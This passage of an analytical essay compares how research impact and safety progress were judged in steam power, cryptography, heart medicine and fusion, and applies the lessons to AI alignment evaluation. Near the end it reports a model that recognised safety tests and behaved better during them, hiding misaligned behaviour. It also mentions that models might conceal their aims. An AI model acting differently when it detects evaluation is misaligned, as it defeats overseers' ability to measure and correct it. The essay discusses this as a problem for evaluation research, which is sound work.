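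Studying a longer period does not automatically make the division of credit more accurate, either. Almost any innovation can be traced to basic science if one goes back far enough, and there is no obvious place to stop. Funders also learn little from very old discoveries about what to pay for now. The crystal research of 1895 may have been indispensable to ferrites, but it was presumably useful for many other things, and nobody could have chosen to fund it for the sake of computers.

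The results also differed partly because the studies chose different kinds of cases. The Hindsight teams mostly studied improved versions of existing equipment, while the TRACES researchers chose innovations of major importance. Isenson himself expected that a study of the first atomic bomb would have produced a different result, because the bomb depended on a few very significant discoveries by Einstein, Fermi and other physicists. The studies defined their categories differently too. Project Hindsight classed the development of a new material as technology, but under the TRACES definitions it could be non-mission research if nobody had a specific use in mind.

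Each study's results favoured its sponsor. The Defense Department learned that its own programmes had directly paid for 85 percent of the events behind its weapons, and the National Science Foundation learned that innovations depend on the kind of research it funds. This could happen without dishonesty, since each sponsor was naturally interested in the kind of cases that favoured it.

Both studies looked only at successes, which is a more serious limitation for anyone deciding what to fund. Suppose a field carried out 7,000 basic projects and 300 applied ones, and that 70 of the basic projects and 30 of the applied ones proved essential to some innovation. Basic research would account for 70 percent of the key events, but only 1 percent of basic projects would have succeeded, compared with 10 percent of applied ones. Calculating these success rates requires counting the failures too. Isenson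 had hoped to measure the return on each dollar of research, but the project never found a way to do it.

### Clinical advances in heart and lung medicine

In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, published a similar study in the journal *Science*. According to Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010), they started from the top ten clinical advances in heart and lung medicine and worked back to the research articles that had been essential to them. They classified 62 percent of these articles as basic research and found that 41 percent had not been clinically oriented when the research was done.

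Sixty-two percent of the articles were basic in content, but only 41 percent had no clinical orientation. At least 21 percent must therefore have been both basic and clinically oriented, and Isenson would probably have called those directed research. At most 41 percent were basic and had no clinical aim, so people who quote 62 percent as evidence for letting scientists follow their curiosity are using the wrong number.

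Policymakers widely took Comroe and Dripps's study as a reason to fund laboratory science. In Britain, the research councils' spending on basic research rose from £444 million in 1991–92 to £769 million in 1998–99, though it would be hard to show how much of the increase was due to the study.

Twenty-five years after the study, Jonathan Grant of the research organization RAND and his colleagues tried to repeat it. They found the method ambiguous, and Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) reports that nobody can rely on the result. A team repeating the work has to choose the advances, find the literature behind each, decide which articles were essential, and then decide which of those were basic. Two careful teams could disagree at every step. This leaves little reason to trust the 62 percent figure, or any other obtained the same way, though it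 does not prove that the true share was lower.

### The disruption index

Tracing ideas by hand is slow and depends on judgement, so researchers have looked for a measure that a computer can calculate from citations. The disruption index, also called the CD index, compares the later papers that cite a work with those that cite its sources (the papers in its own list of references). If later authors cite the work and ignore its sources, it may have made them obsolete. If they cite both, the work has probably reinforced what came before. Let F be the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its sources, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the sources:

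CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

With F = 100, B = 60 and R = 40, the index is (100 − 60)/200 = 0.2. The index runs from −1, for a work that only consolidates earlier research, to 1, for a work that completely displaces it. Researchers usually count citations from the first five years after publication.

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) compares two papers that led to Nobel prizes. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA replaced rival models and scores 0.62 for disruptiveness. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper used established theorems to build a method for calculating the structure of electrons, and it scores −0.22. Turning existing theory into something people can calculate with is much like feasibility engineering. Since Kohn and Sham's paper also led to a Nobel prize, a low score does not mean that a work was unimportant.

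The score also depends on debatable choices in the formula. If the work in the first example had cited one very famous source, R might be 840 instead of 40, and the index would fall from 0.2 to 0.04 even though people used the work in the same way. Some researchers leave R out, which gives 0.25 in both cases. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that several definitions seem equally defensible and may not give similar results.

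### Whether science has become less disruptive

Park and colleagues calculated the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The average for patents on computers and communications fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" became less common in titles, while verbs such as "improve" and "use" became more common. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed nearly constant. They became a smaller share of the total because researchers published far more papers each year, so a lower average does not necessarily mean fewer breakthroughs.

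The main criticism concerns papers whose references are missing from the database. If a work has no recorded references, B and R are both zero, and a single later citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents with this score. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the published histograms, but the averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents with a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. Such errors were more common in older records, which made older research look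 more disruptive.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied by adopting the critics' adjustments. In a statistical model that allowed for works without references, the index for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. Most papers score close to zero, so a difference of that size would move a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile. They also criticized the open database the critics had used for part of their analysis. About a fifth of the sample they could check was not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which have no references that a database could have missed. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked by hand, 48 were also in the database behind the original study, which had correctly recorded the references for 45 of them.

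The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from randomized citation networks. Holst and colleagues shuffled the citations while preserving how many each paper made and received, and found that the average index fell almost exactly as it did in the real data. They concluded that the fall had nothing to do with disruption. Park and colleagues answered that the shuffling largely preserves R, so the index should fall similarly in both networks. When they used the version of the index without R, it still declined in the real networks but stayed flat in the shuffled ones.

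*Nature* published a revised critique and a reply on August 12, 2026. The critique's new title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*, is more cautious than the old one. But VUB, the Brussels university where most of the critics work, announced that almost the whole decline disappears after correction, while INSEAD, Park's business school, announced that what remains is large. These statements conflict less than they seem to. A fall of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the unadjusted fall in the physical sciences, though the comparison is rough because the model also adjusts for other things. So most of the original decline could be an artefact even if the remainder is real and worth explaining.

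Another criticism, which would apply even to perfect records, is that papers now have longer reference lists, so an author who cites a work is more likely to cite its sources too. In the example with counts of 100, 60 and 40, suppose that 25 of the first 100 papers each add one of the work's sources to their references. F falls to 75, B rises to 85, and the index drops from 0.2 to −0.05, although nobody has changed their mind about the work. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue that we should expect the average to fall for this kind of reason. According to The Economist, Petersen and his colleagues' own analysis suggested that disruption may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) also reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has grown since 1980, especially in information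 technology.

On the other side, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), a team that includes the three original researchers, listed 105 studies of the question and found that most point to a decline. Studies that share a measure can share its faults, so the count is weaker evidence than it looks. I find the studies that don't rely on citation data more persuasive, such as those that examine the wording of papers or how quickly new firms displace old ones. Some decline in the average seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

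### Judging a technique that is a few years old

For a young technique, the most useful figures from these studies may be the delays. In Project Hindsight, results from directed basic research took a median of nine years to enter the design of a weapon, and undirected research could take more than twice as long. By late 2026 it had been nine years since Christiano and colleagues trained deep networks on human preferences, and eight since Irving and colleagues proposed debate. Developers have adopted RLHF and not debate, but we would expect debate to be unused by now even if it eventually proved more important. AI research moves much faster than weapons development did in the 1950s, so the normal delay may be shorter, though nobody has measured it for alignment. The studies also measured delays only for ideas that succeeded, and many neglected ideas stay neglected because they don't work.

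The disruption index is less useful here. The usual five-year citation window for the 2022 InstructGPT paper does not close until 2027. Even then, many researchers who cite it will probably also cite the 2017 paper it built on, which would lower its score. The critic could take a low score as confirmation that the idea was old. But a low score would not show that the engineering had little value, just as Kohn and Sham's low score does not show that about their work. A high score would also be hard to interpret, because Park and colleagues cite several studies in which disruption increased in young or fast-changing fields, including AI.

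Project Hindsight's method would be more helpful than its percentages. To check Christiano's claim that RLHF helped later safety research, somebody could take a safety method that developers now use, list the ideas and components its predecessor lacked, and ask the people who built it where each one came from. They could also include methods that failed, which the earlier studies did not. Isenson's teams recovered a larger share of events when the people involved were easy to reach, so the interviews would work better within a few years than after thirty. They would show whether researchers used RLHF in the later work, but would be weaker evidence about what those researchers would have done without it.

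## How four fields decided that safety or reliability had improved

Alignment researchers have to decide whether a safety technique works. Engineers faced the same problem with steam boilers, cryptographers with ciphers, doctors with heart drugs, and physicists with fusion reactors. Each field adopted a rule for judging progress, and each rule misled people at some point.

### Steam power: counting explosions

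Early steam engineers had a good measure of an engine's usefulness but a poor measure of its safety. They compared engines by the work done per bushel of coal, and Cornish mines kept careful public records of it. High-pressure steam did more work per bushel, so engineers had a reason to raise the pressure. James Watt refused to build high-pressure engines because he thought they would explode, but his patent ran out in 1800 and others built them.

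Between 1816 and 1848, 233 boiler explosions on American steamboats killed 2,562 people, according to an official estimate cited in a 1992 paper by the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). Engineers added valves to release excess steam and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson's explanation is that the engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler and had assumed that operators would be careful and competent. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes operators who put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure, and a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

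The science of heat developed late and addressed a different question, how efficient an engine could possibly be. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that the most work an ideal engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. In modern terms, its efficiency cannot exceed 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with a boiler at 180 °C (453 K) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 K) can be at most 31 percent efficient, while some early engines reached only 3 percent. APS's *June 12, 1824* (2009) reports that Carnot's work did not immediately lead to better engines. After 1850, when physicists had built thermodynamics partly on his ideas, designers could compare an engine with the theoretical limit as well as with earlier engines.

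But no one can tell from this theory whether a particular boiler will burst. That depends on the stress in its wall, which is roughly the steam pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes typical boilers on the western rivers of the United States as 42 inches across and a quarter of an inch thick. At 110 pounds per square inch, the stress is 110 × 21 / 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. Sound wrought iron could take several times that. But the stress doubles if rust has eaten away half the wall's thickness, and overheated iron is much weaker, so someone has to examine the actual boiler.

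Experiments on boilers were more useful for safety than the theory of heat. Between 1831 and 1836 the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, with federal money, blew up test boilers in a quarry. Its researchers disproved the popular belief that water in a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen and oxygen. They also showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew of it until the government circulated long extracts in 1849.

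Counting explosions gave a misleading picture of how safety changed. The table uses Langlois and colleagues' estimates for the western rivers. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile.

| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Explosions per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 4 | 0.080 |
| 1840 | 768 | 7 | 0.009 |
| 1852 | 2,036 | 16 | 0.008 |
| 1853 | 2,295 | 5 | 0.002 |
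| 1860 | 2,777 | 6 | 0.002 |

Between 1825 and 1852 the public saw the number of explosions quadruple, but traffic grew fortyfold, so the risk per mile fell by 90 percent.

A federal law of 1838 required steamboat inspections but set no standard for them, and inspectors depended on fees from the owners. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect. A second law, in 1852, required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Langlois and colleagues estimate that this law cut the explosion rate by about 65 percent. They project from the earlier trend that without the law, the rate would have been about four times the actual rate in 1853 but less than twice the actual rate in 1860, so the law may partly have hastened an improvement that was coming anyway. Boats had also recently adopted pumps that kept boilers filled at the dock, which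 may explain some of the decline. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government's research may have mattered more than its regulation, but their model does not measure the effect of research.

In Britain, recorded deaths from boilers on land averaged 71 a year in the 1860s and 33 a year from 1881 to 1885, although the use of steam power had grown. Leveson credits the enforcement of high standards, but that is doubtful for the early part of the decline. Parliament did not require official notice of explosions until 1882, and that law did not provide for inspections. Private inspectors covered less than 20 percent of boilers in 1870. Their clients had good safety records, but Bartrip reports a suspicion that careful owners were the ones who signed up. He lists mild steel, better riveting, more careful operation and better medical care among the other possible causes, and doesn't try to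 estimate how much each contributed.

The United States took longer to reduce boiler deaths. Steam engines there typically ran at 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and 80 in 1890, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam* from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), so operators used some of the gain from better boilers to run at higher pressure. Boiler explosions killed 383 Americans in 1905, compared with 14 people in Britain. That year an explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58, and in 1914 ASME published the first edition of its national boiler code. PHCPPros' *Are Boilers Dangerous?* gives the recent American average as 1.3 deaths a year.

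### Cryptography: surviving attack and proving security

Cryptographers trust a cipher if skilled people have tried to break it and failed. But there may be attacks that nobody has thought of yet, or that somebody has found and kept secret. The second happened with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM developed around 1974 and the US government adopted in 1977. IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected a hidden weakness.

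DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, each of which uses eight small lookup tables called S-boxes. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new attack, differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker obtains encryptions of two messages that differ in a known way. Each round combines the same key bits k with both messages using ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Since (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b, the key does not affect the difference going into an S-box. Some input differences are fairly likely to produce particular output differences, and an attacker who can follow such a pattern through the rounds can recover the key.

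Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team that designed DES, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team had known of differential cryptanalysis by 1974. They had designed the S-boxes to resist the attack and, after discussions with the National Security Agency, kept it secret because it would work against many other ciphers. The best pattern against DES holds across two rounds with probability 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. It must hold six times in a row to cover the twelve rounds that matter, so it succeeds about once in 234⁶, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴, attempts. An attacker would have to get the victim's machine to encrypt roughly that many messages the attacker had chosen.

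The IBM team's precautions gave only partial protection against linear cryptanalysis, an attack the team had not foreseen. Mitsuru Matsui discovered this attack in the early 1990s. It uses near-linear relations between the inputs and outputs of an S-box. The team had limited such relations for single output bits but, as far as Coppersmith remembered, not for combinations of them. Matsui's attack needed about a tenth as much text as differential cryptanalysis, and the attacker did not have to choose the text. Coppersmith still considered it harder than trying every key.

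DES was finally broken by trying every possible key. Its keys had 56 bits, which allows about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ of them, and critics had warned in 1977 that this was too few. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. The lack of a faster attack had been little evidence of how much it would cost to try every key.

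The US standards agency NIST held an open competition for the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It accepted 15 designs in 1998, and the entrants had an incentive to attack each other's. Researchers broke several of them. They tested the rest in weakened versions with fewer rounds, and measured progress by how many rounds an attack could break. By 2000 the best attacks on the Belgian design Rijndael broke six or seven of the ten rounds it uses with 128-bit keys. Its designers had also proved that any differential pattern must pass through at least 25 S-boxes in four rounds, each with a probability of at most 2⁻⁶, so its total probability is at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰. NIST rated Rijndael's safety margin as "adequate" and those of three other finalists as "high", but chose Rijndael partly because it ran efficiently on many kinds of hardware. An attack published in 2011 reduced the work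 of finding a 128-bit key only from 2¹²⁸ to about 2¹²⁶ steps.

Public scrutiny can also miss a flaw for years. SIKE, a cryptographic system meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, was based on ideas published in 2011 and reached the fourth round of a NIST competition. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke one version of it in about an hour on a single processor core, using mathematics from the 1990s.

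The other way to earn trust is a security proof, which shows that anyone who could break the system could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes started a long dispute in 2004 by arguing that people read too much into such proofs. One of their complaints was that turning an attack into a solution can take many more steps than the attack itself. Suppose the hard problem takes at least 2⁸⁰ steps, and the proof solves it by running the attack 2⁴⁰ times. The proof then rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps, and an ordinary computer can run that many in minutes.

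Proofs can also contain mistakes. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption, and it became a standard. About seven years after publication, Victor Shoup found that the proof did not establish as much security as people had believed. Other researchers repaired the result for RSA. A correct proof may also leave out what attackers actually do. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks by tricking devices into reinstalling an old key. Their attack did not contradict the existing proofs about the protocol.

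Defenders of the approach, such as the theorist Oded Goldreich, replied that misreadings and errors are no argument against rigorous definitions and proofs. That seems right, and the critics' examples don't contradict it. Cryptographers learn from a proof which assumptions to attack, which is valuable even when the proof does not settle whether a product is safe.

### Medicine: when a better measurement meant more deaths

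After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many American doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. They were using the frequency of these beats as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, which here was survival.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. Researchers recruited people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. They first tried one or more of the drugs on each patient to find one that removed at least 80 percent of the extra beats. Only patients who responded were then randomly assigned to the effective drug or a placebo, so by the surrogate measure, the treatment had already worked for everyone in the main comparison.

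After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial in 1989 and continued with a third drug, moricizine. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of the 665 patients taking moricizine died, compared with 3 of the 660 not taking it.

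A doctor could hardly have noticed this in ordinary practice, because some heart patients die anyway and a death from the drug looks like a death from the disease. Sidney Goldstein and colleagues reported in 1995 that patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress tended to survive longer, apparently because their hearts were healthier to begin with. A doctor who saw these patients outlive the others might have wrongly credited the drugs.

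In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates, the measurements that trials use in place of the outcome itself. Once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they received should not help us predict the outcome any better. Few surrogates can be shown to pass. In practice, statisticians often compare many trials and check whether the treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome among untreated patients is much weaker evidence that the surrogate is valid.

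The US Food and Drug Administration accepts validated surrogates, such as lower blood pressure, as grounds for ordinary approval. Since 1992 it has also granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on surrogates that are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company normally has to run a further trial to confirm the benefit, and the agency can withdraw approval if the trial fails. A December 2022 law lets the agency require that this trial be under way before approval. The agency's list of surrogates specifies the disease and how the drug works for each entry, because a surrogate that is reliable for one kind of drug may not be for another.

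Always requiring survival data would delay treatments that work. During the AIDS epidemic, patients could not wait years for such data, and measurements of the virus in the blood turned out to predict the benefit of treatment well.

### Fusion: measuring the distance to a threshold

Fusion physicists knew what they had to achieve long before any machine came close. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions for a fusion reactor to produce useful energy. For the usual fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, a plasma keeps itself hot if the fusion reactions heat it at least as fast as it loses energy. Ignoring some losses, the condition is

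n²⟨σv⟩E/4 ≥ 3nT/τ

Here n is the density, T the temperature, τ the time over which heat leaks out, ⟨σv⟩ the reaction rate at that temperature, and E the 3.5 million electronvolts that each reaction leaves in the plasma. Multiplying both sides by 4Tτ/(n⟨σv⟩E) gives

nTτ ≥ 12T²/(⟨σv⟩E)

The right-hand side is near its minimum of roughly 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³ at about 170 million degrees, or 15 keV. Physicists call nTτ the triple product.

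| Machine | Period | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-3, Soviet Union | late 1960s | about 5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.002% |
| Alcator C, United States | early 1980s | about 10²⁰ | 3% |
| JT-60U, Japan | 1996 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 50% |

That is a 30,000-fold increase in less than three decades, or a doubling about every 1.8 years. A funder in 1985 could see real progress even though no machine had produced useful power.

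The triple product does not measure how long a plasma can be sustained, though, or whether the machine's walls can survive the neutrons. JT-60U reached its value briefly and with deuterium alone, so it produced very little fusion power. In 1997 the European machine JET used deuterium and tritium, the fuel planned for power plants, and got 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 24 megawatts of heating. Physicists then needed much larger machines, and much of the visible progress was in how long they could sustain a plasma. In 2025 the German machine Wendelstein 7-X sustained a high triple product for 43 seconds, a record for plasmas lasting that long.

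Physicists knew the threshold but not when they would cross it. The National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses fuel with lasers, aimed to reach ignition by 2012 and missed. In December 2022, it first got more energy out of the fuel than the lasers delivered, with 3.15 megajoules from 2.05. In April 2025, it got 8.6 megajoules from 2.08. But the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so the facility is still far from the energy gain a power station would need.

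### Which of these conditions alignment shares

A field can trust its score more if it knows its target, can see its failures and survive them, and faces nothing that adapts to defeat its methods.

| Field | Was the target known? | Could people see failures and survive them? | Did an adversary adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Yes, a boiler that does not burst | Yes, at the cost of thousands of lives | No, though operators defeated safety devices |
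| Cryptography | Mostly, once someone defined the attacks to resist | Often not, since an attacker can keep a break secret | Yes |
| Heart drugs | Yes, longer survival | Only with a control group | No |
| Fusion | Yes, as a number | Yes, and failures were mostly harmless | No |
| Alignment | Only roughly | Often with present models, perhaps not with much stronger ones | Yes, in several ways |

Fusion is the most attractive comparison but probably the least justified. Alignment researchers can measure how much optimization a reward model withstands, much as physicists measured the triple product, and the KL calculation for rare successes gives a minimum for some tasks. But they have no counterpart to Lawson's condition, because no accepted theory specifies how much is enough for a system more capable than its overseers, and the requirement may rise with each new model.

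The heart trial is a much closer match for RLHF. Raters' approval is a surrogate for what people want, and Raychev and colleagues found, in the judges they tested, that a better predictor can be worse to optimize. Alignment researchers could borrow the statisticians' remedy and check whether techniques that raise a benchmark more also reduce independently measured failures more. They have an advantage over doctors because they can give different treatments to identical copies of a model. But they have no outcome as clear as death, and they can't assume that the next model will respond like the last one, whereas human hearts change very little from one decade to the next.

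The history of steam boilers supports people who expect alignment to advance through many practical fixes, with a full theory arriving late. One forum writer used language models to estimate that steam safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work, mostly by boiler inspectors. The figure is little better than a guess, but the emphasis on inspection fits the history. The comparison works for faults like sycophancy in released chatbots, which users notice and developers can correct. It fails if a single accident could be irreversible, because engineers learned about boilers from hundreds of explosions. It also misses the possibility that a model might recognize a test and behave better during it, which a boiler can't do.

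The main reason to compare alignment with cryptography is that methods in both fields may have to withstand a search for their weaknesses. People who write jailbreaks adapt to each new defence, and training itself searches for errors in the reward model, though nobody intends it to. A sufficiently capable model might also conceal its aims. A technique should therefore earn credit mainly by surviving determined attacks, including attacks on deliberately weakened versions, as AES did. The analogy is imperfect because developers can inspect and retrain a model, while cryptographers have no such power over an enemy. Cryptographers, however, have a precisely specified cipher, and each extra bit in its key doubles the work of trying every key while adding almost no work for the user. Nobody has found a way to strengthen alignment methods that much with so little extra work.

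## Reaching a verdict when the criteria disagree

A technique can do well on one criterion and badly on another, and some criteria are much easier to check than others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research into three kinds by the means people have of evaluating it:

- **Number-go-up research.** People ask whether a precise measurement improved, such as how well a model predicts text or how rarely it flatters users.
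- **Normal science.** People ask whether an experiment was sound, how to interpret it and what it predicts. These questions are fuzzier, but new experiments and mathematical checks can expose a wrong answer. One of Carlsmith's examples is the discovery that models fine-tuned to write insecure code became notably misaligned.
- **Conceptual research.** Neither experiments nor formal methods help much at the time when somebody has to judge the work, so people can only think and argue about it. Philosophy is a typical case, and Carlsmith also puts the original 2018 proposal for debate here.

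Physicists and biologists have a good record of reaching agreement, but philosophers have a much weaker one, so Carlsmith worries most about evaluating conceptual research. Carlsmith classifies research by which checks are available, not by how deep the idea is. Relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could test it, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. Work can also become easier to evaluate over time. Carlsmith notes that as models have become more capable, researchers have been able to test ideas about supervision and deception that used to be more theoretical.

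A verdict on a technique usually mixes all three kinds. Researchers can measure how far a reward model's score can rise before quality falls, or how much of a gap a method closes on a larger model. But no experiment shows how to combine such results into a forecast for a model that nobody has built. Carlsmith makes a similar point about safety cases, which are developers' arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Each piece of evidence may come from an experiment, but judging what the evidence shows as a whole is partly conceptual.

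One commenter replied that normal science also depends on conceptual work, and gave an example from neuroscience. Some sources say nerve cells take about 1 millisecond to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, and others say about 10. Somebody who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers, and conclude that biology is messy. According to the commenter, the 1-millisecond figure is how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between cells, and most of it drifts away rather than being reabsorbed. The commenter expected some alignment experiments to contain the same kind of mistake.

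*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate fell because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action when it noticed one. When Anthropic's researchers weakened this recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8 percent, so the original score alone would have wrongly suggested that the problem was solved.

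Carlsmith answered that someone who suspects such a mistake can usually test the suspicion, so the work still counts as normal science. The commenter only partly agreed. We can check whether a flaw that a reviewer points out is real, but when a reviewer finds no flaws, we can't check that none were missed.

Another commenter would drop the three kinds and sort research by how easily people can verify it. Geologists who doubted plate tectonics eventually had to accept it because there was so much evidence, whereas a bad idea in philosophy can survive forever. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but wanted to keep asking what makes a claim easy to verify.

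The simpler scheme seems better for judging techniques, because a single technique can support both easy and hard claims. It also shows why averaging the criteria is a mistake. Suppose we are 95 percent sure that a technique improves present models but think it only 30 percent likely to withstand the optimization a stronger model would bring. The claim that it will keep stronger models aligned is then at most 30 percent likely, however well it scores on present models. But success on one criterion can make up for failure on another when a claim can come true in several ways. For example, a technique might help later research as a component or by failing in an instructive way.

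### How far expert judgement can fill the gap

When no experiment can settle a claim, people usually ask experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well experts agree about AI safety research and whether AI models can predict their choices. The team used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. For each proposal, four of them gave a score from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs, and revised them. The team checked each researcher's preferences against the other pair's scores.

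The table shows how often researchers in the other pair agreed about which of two answers to the same question was better. Guessing would give 50 percent agreement.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues attribute the rise in agreement from 53 to 68 percent to discussion combined with the filter for confidence. Discussion alone did not raise agreement overall. It may have helped with the strong-confidence preferences, where agreement rose 9 points, but there were only 76 of these before discussion and 65 after, so chance could easily explain the rise. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread a proposal.

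To build the benchmark, the researchers kept only strong-confidence preferences in which the two scores differed by at least 2 points. They added pairs of proposals that answered different questions, and let no proposal appear more than ten times. Without that limit, one proposal would have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. The final benchmark had 92 pairs, and the researchers estimated human agreement on them at 77 percent. That estimate may compare scores from different people, because for many pairs no single outside researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 percent.

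These figures describe unusually clear cases. Only 19 of 353 preferences between answers to the same question passed both filters. A funder choosing among many reasonable proposals mostly faces less clear choices, and on those the experts agreed about as often as they would by chance.

The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, matched the benchmark's labels on 60 percent of pairs. That score may be partly luck, because even if all 19 models had firm preferences unrelated to the researchers', we would expect the luckiest to score about 60 percent on 92 pairs. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when it had more computing power for reasoning, which is some evidence of real ability. Models also tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this.

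Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so the benchmark can hardly rank the models. But the results give little sign that this kind of research judgement improves with general ability.

A commenter doubted that either the researchers or the models, which could not search the web, had enough to form a considered opinion of the proposals. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. WebGPT's raters spent that long comparing two answers to a single question. Another commenter pointed out that the researchers had discussed their choices and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it would be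 fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

A bigger problem with relying on experts is that they can agree and still be wrong. Suppose there is a prevailing opinion about each pair, and each researcher independently follows it 87 percent of the time. Two researchers will then agree on 77 percent of pairs, however often the prevailing opinion is right. If it is always right, each researcher is right 87 percent of the time, but if it is right on only 60 percent of pairs, that falls to 57 percent.

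To measure how accurate expert judgement is, researchers would need questions with known answers. Carlsmith suggests some for testing methods of supervising AI, such as planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments or withholding recent results and asking for predictions. The same tests would work on human experts. A panel could read a set of proposals, predict what each experiment would find, and compare its predictions with the results. TASTE did not do this, since nobody had carried out the proposed projects. Until somebody makes that comparison, expert judgement is useful for finding flaws that others can check, but much less useful for deciding close calls.

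### Interpretability as a test case

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internals. At each step, a network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and many researchers hoped to break it into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. But a single neuron often seemed to have several unrelated functions. In one image model, the same neuron reacted to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts when it has too few to give each concept its own.

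The main tool for separating the concepts is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the first one's activity from a small number of active components. Ideally, each component stands for one recognizable concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on these autoencoders and judged them largely by how accurately they rebuilt the activity. The accuracy improved, but Nanda and colleagues on the team concluded that they had not known how to interpret the improvement. Perfect accuracy would have been very useful, but nobody could say how much a somewhat smaller error helped.

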